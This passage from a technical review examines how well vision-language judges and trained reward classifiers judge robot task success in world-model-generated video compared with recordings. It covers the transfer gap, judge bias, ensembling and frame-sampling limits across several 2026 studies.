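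These differences are less conclusive than they look because the prompts and some run conditions changed along with the format, and the percentages appear to come from only about 18 successful runs. Across ten models, the average share of pairs judged correctly was higher with separate images (34%, up from 16%), but the increase was not statistically significant. An earlier version of *GridWM-Judge* described verdicts as easily changed by differences in wording, order and rendering. In the later paper, none of 180 matched comparisons of frame order, image noise and drawing style remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

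The wording of an instruction can still affect a judge's verdict, as it did in the experiment on clips of a robot moving a can. Chen didn't test RoboJev with rephrased instructions, but calls sensitivity to phrasing a known weakness of such models.

GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 47% of 98 pairs when Zhang and colleagues showed it images, and in 77% when they gave it the simulator's record of the state instead. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in reading the images. But even with the state record, the model misjudged at least one run in almost a quarter of the pairs.

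World models change how footage is presented to a judge. Some output several camera views as tiles in a single picture, while recordings usually come as separate videos. If a judge is less accurate on generated footage, the tiling may be partly responsible, unless the experimenter tiles the recorded frames in the same way.

### Why the studies disagree

GPT-4o scored 0.89 on RT-1 and averaged 0.69 on FailBench. These scores are compatible because FailBench includes assembly, insertion and other tasks where success depends on small details. GPT-4o's scores within FailBench range from 0.54 to 0.85. Results were much closer when two studies used the same kind of footage. On RoboArena, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 0.78 in the test by Wu and Gao, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Gemini 3 Flash in FailBench. With 100 clips each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

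Scores also depend on which failures are tested. FailBench and Chen's RoboJev evaluation both include SO-101 attempts from a collection called ArmnetBench, but the best score on them is 0.78 in FailBench, compared with 0.93 for GPT-6 Astra in Chen's test. FailBench used only attempts by the strongest policy, whose failures are probably closer to success than those of the weaker policies that Chen also included. FailBench also tested different models, none of them frontier models from autumn 2026, so its 0.77 is not a ceiling for current judges.

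Newer models don't fully explain this, however. Both studies also used clips from a collection called Robometer. On these clips, the older Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 in FailBench, while Astra scored 0.78 and Opus 0.74 in Chen's evaluation. FailBench's set may have been easier, because Navasardyan and colleagues had removed attempts labelled as partial progress, duplicate wrist-camera clips and one setup with a moving camera.

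Leaving out unclear videos also raises scores. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot datasets, who could not tell the outcome of 65. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135, or 93.3%. If it only guessed on the unclear clips and got half of them right, its accuracy on all 200 would be about 79%.

A balanced accuracy of 0.75 on generated video could therefore mean no loss for a judge on varied tasks, or a loss of 14 points for GPT-4o on footage like RT-1. To find out which, an experimenter has to show the same judge both the recording of an attempt and a video generated from the same actions, with the same prompt, frame count and layout. The experimenter then has to score the verdict on each video against what that video shows.

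## Vision-language judges on generated footage without retraining

Few published tests run the same judge on recorded and generated versions of the same attempt. Most use only generated videos. People label what each video shows, and researchers count how often a zero-shot judge's answers match the labels. These tests measure a judge's accuracy on generated video, but not how much of its error comes from the video being generated.

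### Agreement with human labels

Tseng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on their Cosmos-based world model's rollouts of four simulated tasks. The robot picks up a cube in Lift, moves a drinks can to another bin in Can, and fits a square nut over a rod in Square. In Tool Hang, it inserts a hook into a base and then hangs a wrench on the hook.

| Task | Gemini's accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer | Steps in an expert demonstration |
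|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.79 | about 0.57 | 45 |
| Can | 0.71 | about 0.58 | 115 |
| Square | 0.68 | about 0.58 | 150 |
| Tool Hang | 0.66 | about 0.55 | 475 |

The third column shows the estimated score of a judge that always gives the same answer. The estimate assumes that the generated videos show success as often as the eight tested policies succeeded in the simulator, which was between 45% and 58% of the time. By that estimate, Gemini scored about 22 points higher than a constant answer on Lift but only about 11 points higher on Tool Hang.

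The reference labels came from people who watched the generated videos, not from the simulator, so the errors are mostly misreadings of the video. Some may instead come from different criteria for success. Gemini had to apply the strict criteria described earlier, while the paper describes the human task only as deciding whether the rollout was completed successfully. A person could therefore pass a blurred success that Gemini's instructions required it to fail.

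Tseng and colleagues observe that the judge is more accurate on shorter videos. But the policy rollouts in their training data last 400 steps for Lift, Can and Square, and 700 for Tool Hang. If the test rollouts had the same limits, video length can't explain the drop from 0.79 to 0.68 over the first three tasks. The precision each task demands may explain it better. A cube in the air is obvious in almost any frame, but a nut on the rod looks much like one resting against it.

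A second test covers more judges and more kinds of robot. *WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 468 generated clips of robot arms and humanoids, each with a human verdict. The video generators receive a starting image and a written instruction rather than a robot's actions, so the clips have no real outcome to compare with and can only be labelled by the outcome they depict.

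The best judge was Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with an accuracy of 74.4% and an F1 score of 69.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of accepted clips that show success. F1 can overstate how well a lenient judge performs. If half the clips show success, a judge that accepts every clip has an F1 of 67%.

Kimi's accuracy of 74.4% means 348 correct verdicts and 120 wrong ones. With 120 errors, an F1 of 69.5% requires 137 correctly accepted successes, so the other 211 correct verdicts must be rejected failures. Kimi's balanced accuracy must therefore be between about 0.74 and 0.82, depending on how the errors divide between false positives and missed successes. The best detector in FailBench scored 0.77 on recorded footage, so Kimi's result does not suggest that generated video is harder to judge, although the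 tasks are different.

Khose and colleagues also report that the judge's results correlate only weakly with human completion rates ($r = 0.287$, $p = 0.248$). These values imply only about 18 data points and a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the judge might be useless for comparing completion rates or fairly good at it.

*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot world models, used the open-weight model InternVL3-78B to judge whether each generated video shows the task being completed. The model agreed with human labels on 42 of 48 episodes, or 87.5% (95% confidence interval about 75% to 94%). This is the highest accuracy of any of the tests, but the test was also the smallest.

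Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 episodes were successes, but one outcome may have been much more common than the other. They give a rank correlation of 0.545 between the judge's score and the human label. If that score is simply the judge's 0 or 1, a correlation that low with six errors means that the rarer outcome made up at most about nine episodes. Always giving the more common answer would then have been right at least 81% of the time. It is also unclear which version of the judge they validated. The appendix describes a single verdict on the whole video, but the main text describes a weighted combination of verdicts on separate frames.

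### Lenient judges, strict judges and votes

In *WFM-Eval*, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B accepted too many clips, while Qwen2.5-VL rejected too many of the same set. Cosmos-Reason1, an Nvidia model for physical reasoning, split its errors more evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections but was less accurate overall than Kimi. A developer would therefore get a higher estimated success rate from Qwen3-VL than from Qwen2.5-VL on identical videos.

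Combining such judges could improve accuracy. Suppose two lenient judges each accept 90% of successes and 50% of failures, while a strict one accepts 50% of successes and 10% of failures. Each has a balanced accuracy of 0.70. If they made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would accept 90% of successes and 30% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

Khose and colleagues found that ensembling did not cancel the judges' biases, though they give no scores for the ensembles. The biases probably remain because the judges have trouble with the same clips. When the frames don't show whether the fingers closed on an object, lenient judges accept the clip and strict ones reject it, so the majority vote depends on how many of the judges are lenient. The same may happen on camera footage, since voting also helped little in FailBench.

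Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), which compares image encodings for robot world models, had three open-weight models rate the same rollouts. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and kept the consensus of the two that agreed best, InternVL 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. Two judges that are both too generous would also agree well, and *WFM-Eval* found that InternVL3.5-14B and an older Qwen model were too generous. The paper also checks that its main trend appears in measures that don't use a vision-language model. This makes it less likely that the trend comes only from the judges' errors, but it doesn't show how often the consensus is wrong.

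### Taking away the correct video

Shang and colleagues include frames from a correct execution in their judge's input. Yang and colleagues removed the reference video from their completion judge's input because the judge compared arm poses. It tended to fail videos in which the generated arm followed a different path from the recorded one, even when the object ended up in the right place, and so penalised world models for differences in motion.

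The new version of the judge receives 16 evenly spaced frames and the instruction in one request. Yang and colleagues prompt it to follow the object through the whole sequence and not to require any particular arm pose. They chose a single request over separate verdicts on each frame because a robot may finish the task halfway through and then move its arm away. A judge that looks at late frames one by one could miss that the robot had finished the task.

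The judge's accuracy with the reference included is not reported, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Without a reference, the judge must also infer from one sentence how the finished scene should look, which is easier for an apple on a shelf than for a folded cloth.

Like the prompt of Shang and colleagues, this prompt does not tell the judge to check whether the robot caused the result. *MIRABENCH* scores implausible object changes separately, so a rollout can pass on task completion but fail on plausibility. Judges may also be poor at such checks. *RoboWorM* (2026) compared vision-language judges with human raters on generated robot video and found that the judges struggled with physical plausibility and with consistency between camera views.

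### A judge validated only by its rankings

Jeon and colleagues use GPT-4o to apply their 0-to-5-point rubric. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, the ICML 2026 version of this work, Jeon, Ye and colleagues call the pipeline WorldArena. The later version is named RoboWorld. The pipeline is unrelated to Shang and colleagues' *WorldArena* benchmark.

Each rollout lasts 30 seconds. A script takes one frame per second and splits the frames into two halves of 15. GPT-4o scores each half separately, and the higher score counts. A policy therefore gets credit for a success in either half, but the judge also has two chances to make a false positive. If GPT-4o wrongly awarded full marks to 10% of failed halves, and its errors in the two halves were independent, 19% of failed rollouts would count as successes.

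GPT-4o must judge progress from the two fixed cameras and use the wrist camera only to spot faults in the world model, such as a vanished object. When Jeon and colleagues let it use all three views to judge success, the rank correlation with the real-robot leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862. They attribute this to the larger number of artifacts in the wrist view. Artifacts may mislead the judge, but the wrist camera also moves quickly and shows little of the scene, so its view could be hard to interpret even in a real recording. With only eight policies, the drop also amounts to just a few changes in rank.

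They also replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the linear correlation between their scores and the leaderboard fell only from 0.989 to 0.944, so the ranking doesn't depend heavily on one judge. But neither test compares individual verdicts with human labels, and a judge can rank policies well while getting many verdicts wrong. Wu and Gao's GPT-5 judge was wrong on 22 of 100 recorded clips. If its error rates were the same for every policy, its estimated success rate would still rise linearly with the true rate, and with enough rollouts it would rank the policies perfectly.

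### The transfer gap

The accuracy a judge loses on generated video is its transfer gap: accuracy on recorded clips minus accuracy on generated clips, for the same tasks and under the same labelling rule. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$G = P(V=D\mid\text{recorded}) - P(V=D\mid\text{generated})$$

A positive gap means the judge is less accurate on generated video. Both terms are based on the outcome shown in the video, so a world model that wrongly predicts success doesn't add to the gap if the judge labels that outcome correctly. Balanced accuracy is the better measure if successes are more common in one set of clips than in the other.

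Subtracting scores from different studies doesn't work, because a low score on generated clips may reflect a weakness the judge also has on recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.66 on Tool Hang, an assembly task, could be an example, since assembly was also the hardest kind of footage in FailBench.

Tseng and colleagues had most of what they needed to compare the judge's accuracy on generated and rendered video. They ran every policy in the simulator to obtain its true success rate, so the same judge could have scored rendered videos of those runs. Khose and colleagues had recordings of correct executions for some tasks. They could have used these to test whether the judge misses more successes in generated video, but not whether it accepts more failures.

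Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to a paired test of an unadapted judge in *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering*. They compare a video model that receives the robot's planned motion as numbers with one that receives a rendered video of the robot carrying it out in empty space. To test whether the generated videos preserve the outcome of a task, they had GPT-5.4 judge 12 frames from each of 256 clips of a simulated humanoid. Its verdicts matched the simulator's outcomes in 81.6% of cases when it was given the simulator's own video, and in 64.5% and 66.4% of cases when it was given videos the two models generated from the same actions.

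That is a drop of 15 to 17 points, but it isn't the transfer gap, because the reference is what happened in the simulator rather than what the generated video shows. Let $w$ be the share of generated clips that depict the correct outcome, and $j$ the share that the judge reads correctly. A verdict matches the simulator when the world model and the judge are both right, or when both are wrong and their errors cancel. If their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

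$$A = wj + (1-w)(1-j)$$

If GPT-5.4 judges generated video as well as rendered video, then $j = 0.816$, and the measured scores imply that $w$ is about 0.73 for one world model and 0.76 for the other. The whole drop could then come from world models showing the wrong outcome in about a quarter of the clips, with no transfer gap. If the world models are wrong in only one clip in ten, the transfer gap is 11 to 14 points. If they are never wrong, the transfer gap accounts for the whole drop of 15 to 17 points.

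Some evidence suggests that the world models cause much of the drop. In a second test, with 100 rollouts from another simulator, the judge's verdicts matched the true outcomes in 66% of cases for the world model that received rendered motion, but only 49% for the one that received numbers. The judge was the same, so the difference must come from the videos. Kim and colleagues note that the second model often shows the intended action as weak or misplaced. If a video shows the arm barely reaching the object, the judge is right to call it a failure, even if the rollout succeeded in the simulator.

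This may also explain part of the bias they found towards failure verdicts, which was strongest for that model. The rest could come from GPT-5.4 itself, which accepted only 6% of the successes in *GridWM-Judge*.

In the same paper, the judge's accuracy on a selected set of 160 humanoid clips was 75.0% for rendered motion and 70.6% for numbers. Kim and colleagues included only clips whose outcome the judge had identified correctly from the simulator's video. This makes sense for comparing world models, because it removes clips that the judge can't read in any form. But it also makes accuracy on the original videos 100% by construction, so subtracting the other figures from 100% would greatly overstate the loss.

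| Study | Judge | Reference for generated clips | Same judge on recorded or rendered clips? | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tseng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human labels | No | Unknown |
| Khose and colleagues | Six models | Human labels | No | Unknown |
| Yang and colleagues | InternVL3-78B | Human labels | No | Unknown |
| Jeon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Policy leaderboard only | No | Unknown |
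| Wu and Gao | GPT-5 | None | Yes, 100 clips | Unknown |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Simulator outcomes | Yes, 256 clips | About 0 to 17 points, if errors are independent |

None of these judges is among the frontier models of autumn 2026. Newer models may judge recordings more accurately, but the gap between recordings and generated video may not shrink, because a model could improve equally on both or only on recordings.

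Even a properly paired test can produce a false gap in accuracy if the human labels are less reliable for generated clips. For example, a judge might be right 80% of the time on both kinds of video. If people mislabel 2% of the recordings and 10% of the generated clips, independently of the judge's errors, its measured accuracy would be about 79% on the recordings and 74% on the generated clips. Several people should therefore label each clip, and the experimenter should report how often they disagree.

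Sharma and colleagues tell their judge in the prompt that the video is generated, which would be false for a recording. Using the same note for generated clips and recordings would therefore misinform the judge about the recordings, but using it only for generated clips would mix the effect of the note with the effect of the footage. An experimenter could measure the two effects separately by running both kinds of video with and without the note.

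A small test would detect only a very large gap. Suppose the judge is right about only one of the two versions in 30% of pairs. With 48 pairs, the size of Yang and colleagues' validation set, the margin of error on the gap would be about 15 points either way. Detecting a gap of ten points with 80% probability would take about 230 pairs. Kim and colleagues already have 256 pairs, but each generated clip still needs a human label.

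## Trained evaluators and reward classifiers on generated footage

*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a report on a robot world model by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, includes a kind of paired test that has not been done for zero-shot judges. The researchers ran one detector on both simulator videos and generated videos of the same attempts, and people labelled what the generated videos showed. The detector was about one percentage point less accurate on generated video. Its training data included generated video, so the test shows how small the gap can be after such training, but not how large it was before.

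### From labelled clips to a verdict

Training starts with clips that carry a label $y$, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The detector outputs a probability of success $p$ for each clip, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

When the detector outputs 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if the video shows a success and 2.3 if it shows a failure, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

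The probability can come from an output head, a small added layer that turns the model's internal features into a number, as in the classifier of Zhu and colleagues. A vision-language model can also provide the probability without an added layer. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asks the model whether the robot completed the task and uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes".

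A threshold then turns the probability into a verdict. Developers usually choose it using held-out labelled clips, and it suits later clips only if they resemble those. Zhu and colleagues, for example, balance successes and failures in every training batch. After balanced training, a well-calibrated score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success when half the clips are successes, but a 31% chance when only a tenth are.

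### What the choice of training clips changes

Clips of real attempts are hard to collect, and failures are often scarce. One workaround is to create failure clips from successful ones. ReWiND, a detector that *Robometer* (2026) uses for comparison, trains on rewound videos that imitate a policy losing progress. Very small training sets may not be enough. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) excluded a classifier fine-tuned on a single demonstration from its offline test of reward models, partly because the classifier's results were too low.

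Engine-rendered clips are cheap to produce, and the simulator labels them automatically. But like real clips, they contain none of the impossible events that occur in generated video.

Generated clips do contain these events, but it is less obvious how to label them. A person can label the depicted outcome. If the world model replayed recorded actions, the real outcome is already known, but using it as the label changes what the detector learns. In the earlier example, the world model shows 90 of 100 real successes and 20 of 100 real failures as successes. Of the 110 videos that show success, 90 have the label 1. If nothing visible separates the two groups, the detector's best score for each of these videos is 0.82.

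That score also depends on the policy. If failures were nine times as common as successes, only a third of the videos showing success would be labelled 1. A detector trained on them would learn to give depicted successes a score of 0.33, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject them all, even if the detector recognised each one. Human labels of the depicted outcome avoid this problem, but a detector trained on them will accept a convincing but false prediction of success.

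### Pelican-Sim's paired test

The evaluator in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* is a version of Qwen3-VL-2B, an open-weight vision-language model with two billion parameters. The researchers froze its original weights and trained small added matrices, a method called LoRA, along with three output heads. One head estimates the probability of success, another how far the task has progressed, and the third whether the video is visually valid. The evaluator receives 16 evenly spaced frames, the instruction, and a checklist of success and failure conditions. Its training clips came from the simulator and the world model, and people labeled them for all three outputs.

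The researchers ran five checkpoints of one policy on five tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for robot manipulation. They then gave the world model the same starting images and action sequences. RoboTwin's task checker labelled the 1,000 simulator videos. Three people labelled 700 of the corresponding generated videos, and the majority decided whether each showed success.

| Measure | 1,000 simulator videos | 700 generated videos |
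|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| Calibration error | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Average error in estimated progress (scale 0 to 1) | 0.061 | 0.078 |

Calibration error is the average difference between the detector's confidence and how often it is right. All five measures are slightly worse on generated video, but the difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. A gap of ten points or more is therefore very unlikely for this evaluator on these tasks, unless differences in labelling or sampling hide it. The evidence on GPT-5.4 couldn't rule out a gap that large for a zero-shot judge.

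Labelling could hide some of the gap, because the checker labels simulator videos from exact positions, while people label generated videos by what they can see. Suppose the checker's label contradicts the visible outcome in 3% of simulator videos, perhaps because a block rests just outside its target. If these cases are unrelated to the evaluator's mistakes, its true accuracy on simulator video is about 95.3%, and the gap is 3.9 points. If instead the checker's labels match the visible outcomes and the human majority is wrong about 3% of the generated videos, the evaluator's accuracy on generated video is about 94.0%, slightly higher than on simulator video.

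The choice of clips also affects measured accuracy. The 700 generated videos are a score-stratified subset, which the researchers selected from different score ranges instead of purely at random. If an evaluator is right on 98% of clear clips and 70% of uncertain ones, its accuracy is 92.4% when 20% of the clips are uncertain and 89.6% when 30% are. That 2.8-point difference is larger than the measured gap. Scoring only the 700 matching simulator videos, or weighting the generated ones back to their original proportions, would remove this effect.

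The published scores also don't separate false positives from missed successes. A balanced accuracy of 90.8% means recall and specificity add up to 181.6%, so the false-positive rate on generated video could be as high as 18.4%.

The generated videos may also have been unusually easy to judge. When the full version of the world model reproduces recorded frames, its squared pixel error is roughly 4.5 and 6.5 times as large on two datasets of real robots as it is on RoboTwin. The validation used a faster version of the model, but the same contrast probably applies. A test on generated video of real robots could therefore find a larger gap.

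### Keeping success and validity apart

The third head in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* addresses the dispute over strict and lenient prompts. It scores visual validity separately, with an AUROC of 0.953 on generated video, so a developer doesn't have to put both judgments into one verdict. To choose between candidate action sequences, the researchers combine the three outputs as

$$u = a\,[\,q + \lambda(1-q)\,p\,]$$

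where $a$ is validity, $q$ the probability of success, $p$ the estimated progress and $\lambda$ the weight given to progress. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a broken video of an apparent success ($a=0.2$, $q=0.9$, $p=1$) scores 0.19. A clean video of a near miss ($a=0.95$, $q=0.1$, $p=0.75$) scores 0.42. The robot would therefore carry out the actions from the near miss, although the video of them shows failure. Like a strict prompt, this formula can penalise good actions that the world model draws badly.

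In reinforcement learning, the researchers go further and discard rollouts below a validity threshold.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, put outcome and image quality on one scale from 0 to 3.

| Score | Does the generated outcome match the real one? | Quality of the generated video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

A video of a failed attempt can score 3 if the real attempt also failed. The score therefore measures how well the world model predicted the outcome ($D=S$), while a success detector judges whether the attempt succeeded.

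Ma and colleagues sampled rollouts from more than 100 teams in a public competition, and three annotators scored each one. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to predict the score and explain it. The explanation contains far more words than the score, so ordinary language-model training would mostly reward good explanations. They therefore gave the score a weight of 8 in the loss and words in the explanation weights as low as 0.05, at which 100 words count for less than the score.

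On more than 5,000 generated videos, the model's score matched the human score exactly 87.8% of the time and was within one level 99.2% of the time. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.757. Ma and colleagues call this "near-perfect agreement", but a one-level error can reverse the judgment about the outcome. This happens when the model confuses a 2 with a 1, whereas confusing a 3 with a 2 misjudges only the image quality. Agreement on the outcome could therefore be anywhere from 87.8% to 99.2%.

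The scores also varied little. The squared error and the weighted kappa (agreement corrected for chance) together imply a standard deviation of about half a level. High exact agreement is easier to reach when most videos have similar scores.

It is also unclear how the model can detect whether the generated outcome matches the real one. Ma and colleagues describe its input as generated video from three cameras and a task-specific prompt, and don't include the recording of the real attempt. Unless the prompt gives the real outcome, the model has to infer it from clues in the generated video, such as distortion around the gripper. These clues may be informative in video from the world models it was trained on but misleading in video from others.

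Fine-tuning seems to help evaluators judge physical contact. When Ma and colleagues prompted an untuned Qwen3-VL to rate contact, force and friction, its ratings correlated with the human scores at −0.11 across the competition entries, compared with 0.84 for its ratings of whether the video followed the instruction.

### Asking for more than a bare yes

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B because they found the zero-shot version too inaccurate. They trained it on labelled rollouts from a real robot for 200 steps of 128 clips each. In the first round of their method, they collected 50 rollouts for each of five kinds of task. If these 250 rollouts were the whole training set, training used each one about 100 times. They then used the fine-tuned model to select successful rollouts from a world model as training data for the policy.

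The model still marked too many failures as successes when prompted for a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues labelled 40 rollouts by hand and compared their labels with the model's answers.

| Human label | Model answered yes | Model answered no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The model's recall was 68% and its specificity 56%, for a balanced accuracy of 62%. With only 18 failures in the sample, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. Guo and colleagues describe the model as overly optimistic, but it accepted 23 rollouts when 22 had succeeded, so its estimate of the success rate was close to correct. This happened because it accepted eight failures and rejected seven successes, which nearly offset each other in the total. The accepted failures still matter when the model selects training data,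 because they make up eight of the 23 rollouts it would keep.

Guo and colleagues therefore accepted a rollout only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that false positives fell substantially. A higher threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so the model would still miss the seven successes it had already missed and might miss others. This is acceptable when a world model can generate hundreds more rollouts, but it would make estimates of a policy's success rate too low.

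The paper doesn't specify whether the 40 rollouts were real or generated, so the 62% is not evidence about generated video in particular. The errors could come from the switch from real to generated video if the rollouts were generated, but if they were real, the detector was already poor on the kind of video it was trained on.

### A reward head inside the world model

The detectors described so far are separate from the world model. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, instead attach a reward head to the world model itself. It reads the compact internal code from which the decoder produces the frames, and it outputs a reward $\hat r_t$ for each time step. Training minimises the video loss and the reward error together:

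$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda\sum_t (\hat r_t - r_t)^2$$

The true rewards $r_t$ come from attempts with known outcomes, including many near misses in which a small positioning error made the robot fail. A generated rollout counts as a success if the predicted reward exceeds 0.9.

On six simulated and two real-robot tasks, with 50 samples each, this verdict matched the true outcome in 76% to 94% of cases, averaging 87.25%. The outcome visible in the final frames matched it in 78% to 94% of cases, averaging 88.5%. The samples came from the "within set", which may mean that they resembled or overlapped with the training data.

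Both figures use the real outcome as the reference, so neither measures how often the reward head agrees with the video. The two can have similar averages but be wrong about different attempts. They would agree on 97% of attempts if their errors overlapped as much as possible, but on only 76% if they were never wrong about the same attempt.

Liu, Bai and colleagues also gave the generated frames for three of the tasks to an untuned Qwen3-VL-8B. Its verdicts matched the true outcome 84% of the time on two tasks, but only 58% on the third, a simulated one. The frames for that task showed the true outcome in 90% of cases, so incorrect frames could explain at most 5 of the judge's 21 wrong verdicts. It must have misread at least 16 of the 50 videos, or 32%. The reward head reached 90% on the same task, so better verdicts were possible without changing the video.

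Joint training also makes the generated video more likely to show the true outcome. When Liu, Bai and colleagues trained the world model without the reward head, the share of videos showing the true outcome fell on all three tasks, from 92% to 68%, from 90% to 70%, and from 90% to 80%. They attribute this to the reward signal, which pushes the model to represent successes and failures differently. The drawback is that the generator and the detector share most of their weights, so an error in the shared weights can produce both a false success and a high reward for it. A separate detector might catch the mistake.

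### Classifiers trained on recorded or rendered clips

Zhu and colleagues train their classifier on recorded attempts and then use it to score generated ones. *Robometer*, a general reward model, is trained to estimate progress at each frame and to compare attempts, and is tested on unfamiliar tasks and robots. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* chose its rewards for use in a world model but tested them on about 10,000 simulator rollouts for each of four task sets. A good score in either kind of test doesn't establish how the detector will behave on generated frames.

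There is little direct evidence on how well classifiers trained on recorded footage judge generated video. Even a small increase in errors on single clips could matter, because Zhu and colleagues count a rollout as successful if any one of its clips scores above the threshold. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 0.2% of clips from recorded failures and its errors are independent. It would then accept 8.6% of failed rollouts that are 45 clips long. If artifacts in generated video raised the rate per clip to 0.4%, it would accept 16.5%, nearly twice as many.

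*GroundedDream*, by Liu and colleagues, provides an indirect test. It measures how well generated rollouts separate action sequences that really succeed from those that fail, presumably using the reward classifier's scores. The AUROC was 0.712 with the original world model and 0.849 after further training to make the model's physical predictions more accurate. If the classifier was the same in both cases, much of the original shortfall came from the videos, which may have shown the wrong outcomes or shown the right ones in a form the classifier couldn't recognize. Labeling the outcome shown in each video would distinguish these explanations.

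### What training on generated clips shows about the gap

Pelican-Sim's evaluator, with only two billion parameters, judged generated video almost as well as simulator video. At least on these five tasks, the generated frames usually contained enough information to decide the outcome. The low scores of some zero-shot judges are therefore not inevitable when the video is generated.

The result doesn't show that the generated training clips made the difference. To check, a developer would train two copies of the same evaluator on equal numbers of clips, one on simulator video alone and one on a mixture of simulator and generated video, and test both on the same pairs. If the copy trained only on simulator video scored 92% on simulator video and 80% on generated video, the generated clips would have closed most of a 12-point gap. If it scored 92% and 91%, the developer could have used only labelled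 simulator clips, which are much cheaper.

Even a clear benefit from training on one world model's footage might not carry over to another. A detector can learn the defects of one generator, such as the way it blurs a closing gripper, and a later version may produce different ones. Specialised detectors in FailBench did worse than the general models they were built from, and RoboJev lost its advantage on unfamiliar robots. An unfamiliar world model could have the same effect. Researchers could test this on the rollouts that Ma and colleagues collected from more than 100 teams, by training the evaluator on some teams' videos and measuring its accuracy on the others'.

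## Blur, flicker and defects between sampled frames

A judge can see blur and smeared texture in a single frame, though blur can hide the detail that shows whether the task succeeded. To detect flicker or a brief glitch, such as a cup that disappears for a fifth of a second, the judge must receive the right frames and compare them. Most judges see only a small sample of the frames, which may not include the glitch.

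### Blur at the point of contact

Judging success often depends on seeing a gap of only a few pixels, such as the one between a gripper's finger and a handle. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. If a dark gap is three pixels wide and the blur averages over nine, the gap keeps only a third of its contrast, and a judge could easily mistake it for a shadow. The arm is large enough to stay clear, so the judge can still see that the gripper went to the right place, but not whether it is holding anything.

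Some judges tend to accept unclear clips and others tend to reject them, so the same blur would probably raise a policy's estimated success rate under one judge and lower it under another.

Blur in a generated video also differs from blur in a recording. Motion blur in a recording hides a real gap or contact that a faster shutter would have shown, while generated blur has no real event behind it. If later frames show the object rising with the gripper, they settle whether it was grasped. But if a peg ends up as a smear at the edge of its hole, the video shows no clear outcome, and "unjudgeable" may be the only correct verdict.

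### How often a judge misses a glitch

Suppose a video has $T$ frames and a script picks $K$ of them at even spacing, including the first and the last. The distance between neighbouring samples is

$$s=\frac{T-1}{K-1}$$

A glitch that lasts $d$ frames, with $d<s$, usually contains one sampled frame or none. If it is equally likely to start anywhere, it contains one with a probability of about $d/s$, so

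$$P(\text{missed})\approx 1-\frac{d}{s}$$

With 16 samples from 93 frames, $s$ is about 6.1, and the judge misses a three-frame glitch about half the time. An exact count gives nearly the same result, since 47 of the 91 possible starting positions put the glitch entirely between samples. With 16 samples from 700 frames, the length of the Tool Hang rollouts in Tseng and colleagues' training data, $s$ is 46.6, and the judge misses a ten-frame glitch about 79% of the time.

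The table applies the formula to the frame counts of four judges described earlier, assuming even spacing.

| Frames sampled | Used by | Chance of missing 3 frames in 93 | Chance of missing 10 frames in 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shang and colleagues | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | Chen | 71% | 87% |
| 16 | Yang and colleagues | 51% | 79% |
| 32 | Wu and Gao | 0% | 56% |

A judge would need to sample 71 frames to be sure of catching the ten-frame glitch. Jeon and colleagues instead sample at a fixed rate of one frame per second, so their judge misses a 0.2-second glitch 80% of the time, however long the rollout is.

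The formula assumes that glitches occur at random moments, but a world model that generates video in chunks may produce them at regular intervals. In a 240-frame rollout made of 15 chunks of 16 frames, sixteen evenly spaced samples would be 15.9 frames apart, so every sample would fall close to a chunk boundary. If each chunk had a three-frame glitch in the middle, the judge would miss all 15. If the glitches came at independent random moments, it would miss all 15 only about 4% of the time. Shifting each sample by a small random amount would remove most of this risk.

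Sparse sampling does less harm on recordings, because real objects persist. If a cup is on the table in one sampled frame and in the same place half a second later, it was almost certainly there in between. Chen's results fit this, since the AUROC of RoboJev's base model on unfamiliar robots was 0.880 with four frames and 0.900 with ten, although the prompt wording also changed. A judge of generated video can't safely fill in the missing frames this way, so a frame count that works on recordings may be too low for rollouts.

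Detectors can choose frames by their content instead of sampling more of them. *KITE* (2026), a system for analysing robot failures, selects frames by motion. Its answers got worse when evenly spaced frames replaced the selected ones, especially answers about when and where a failure first became visible. On generated video, the same method might catch glitches, since an object's sudden disappearance changes many pixels at once, but it might also select frames that show only harmless flicker.

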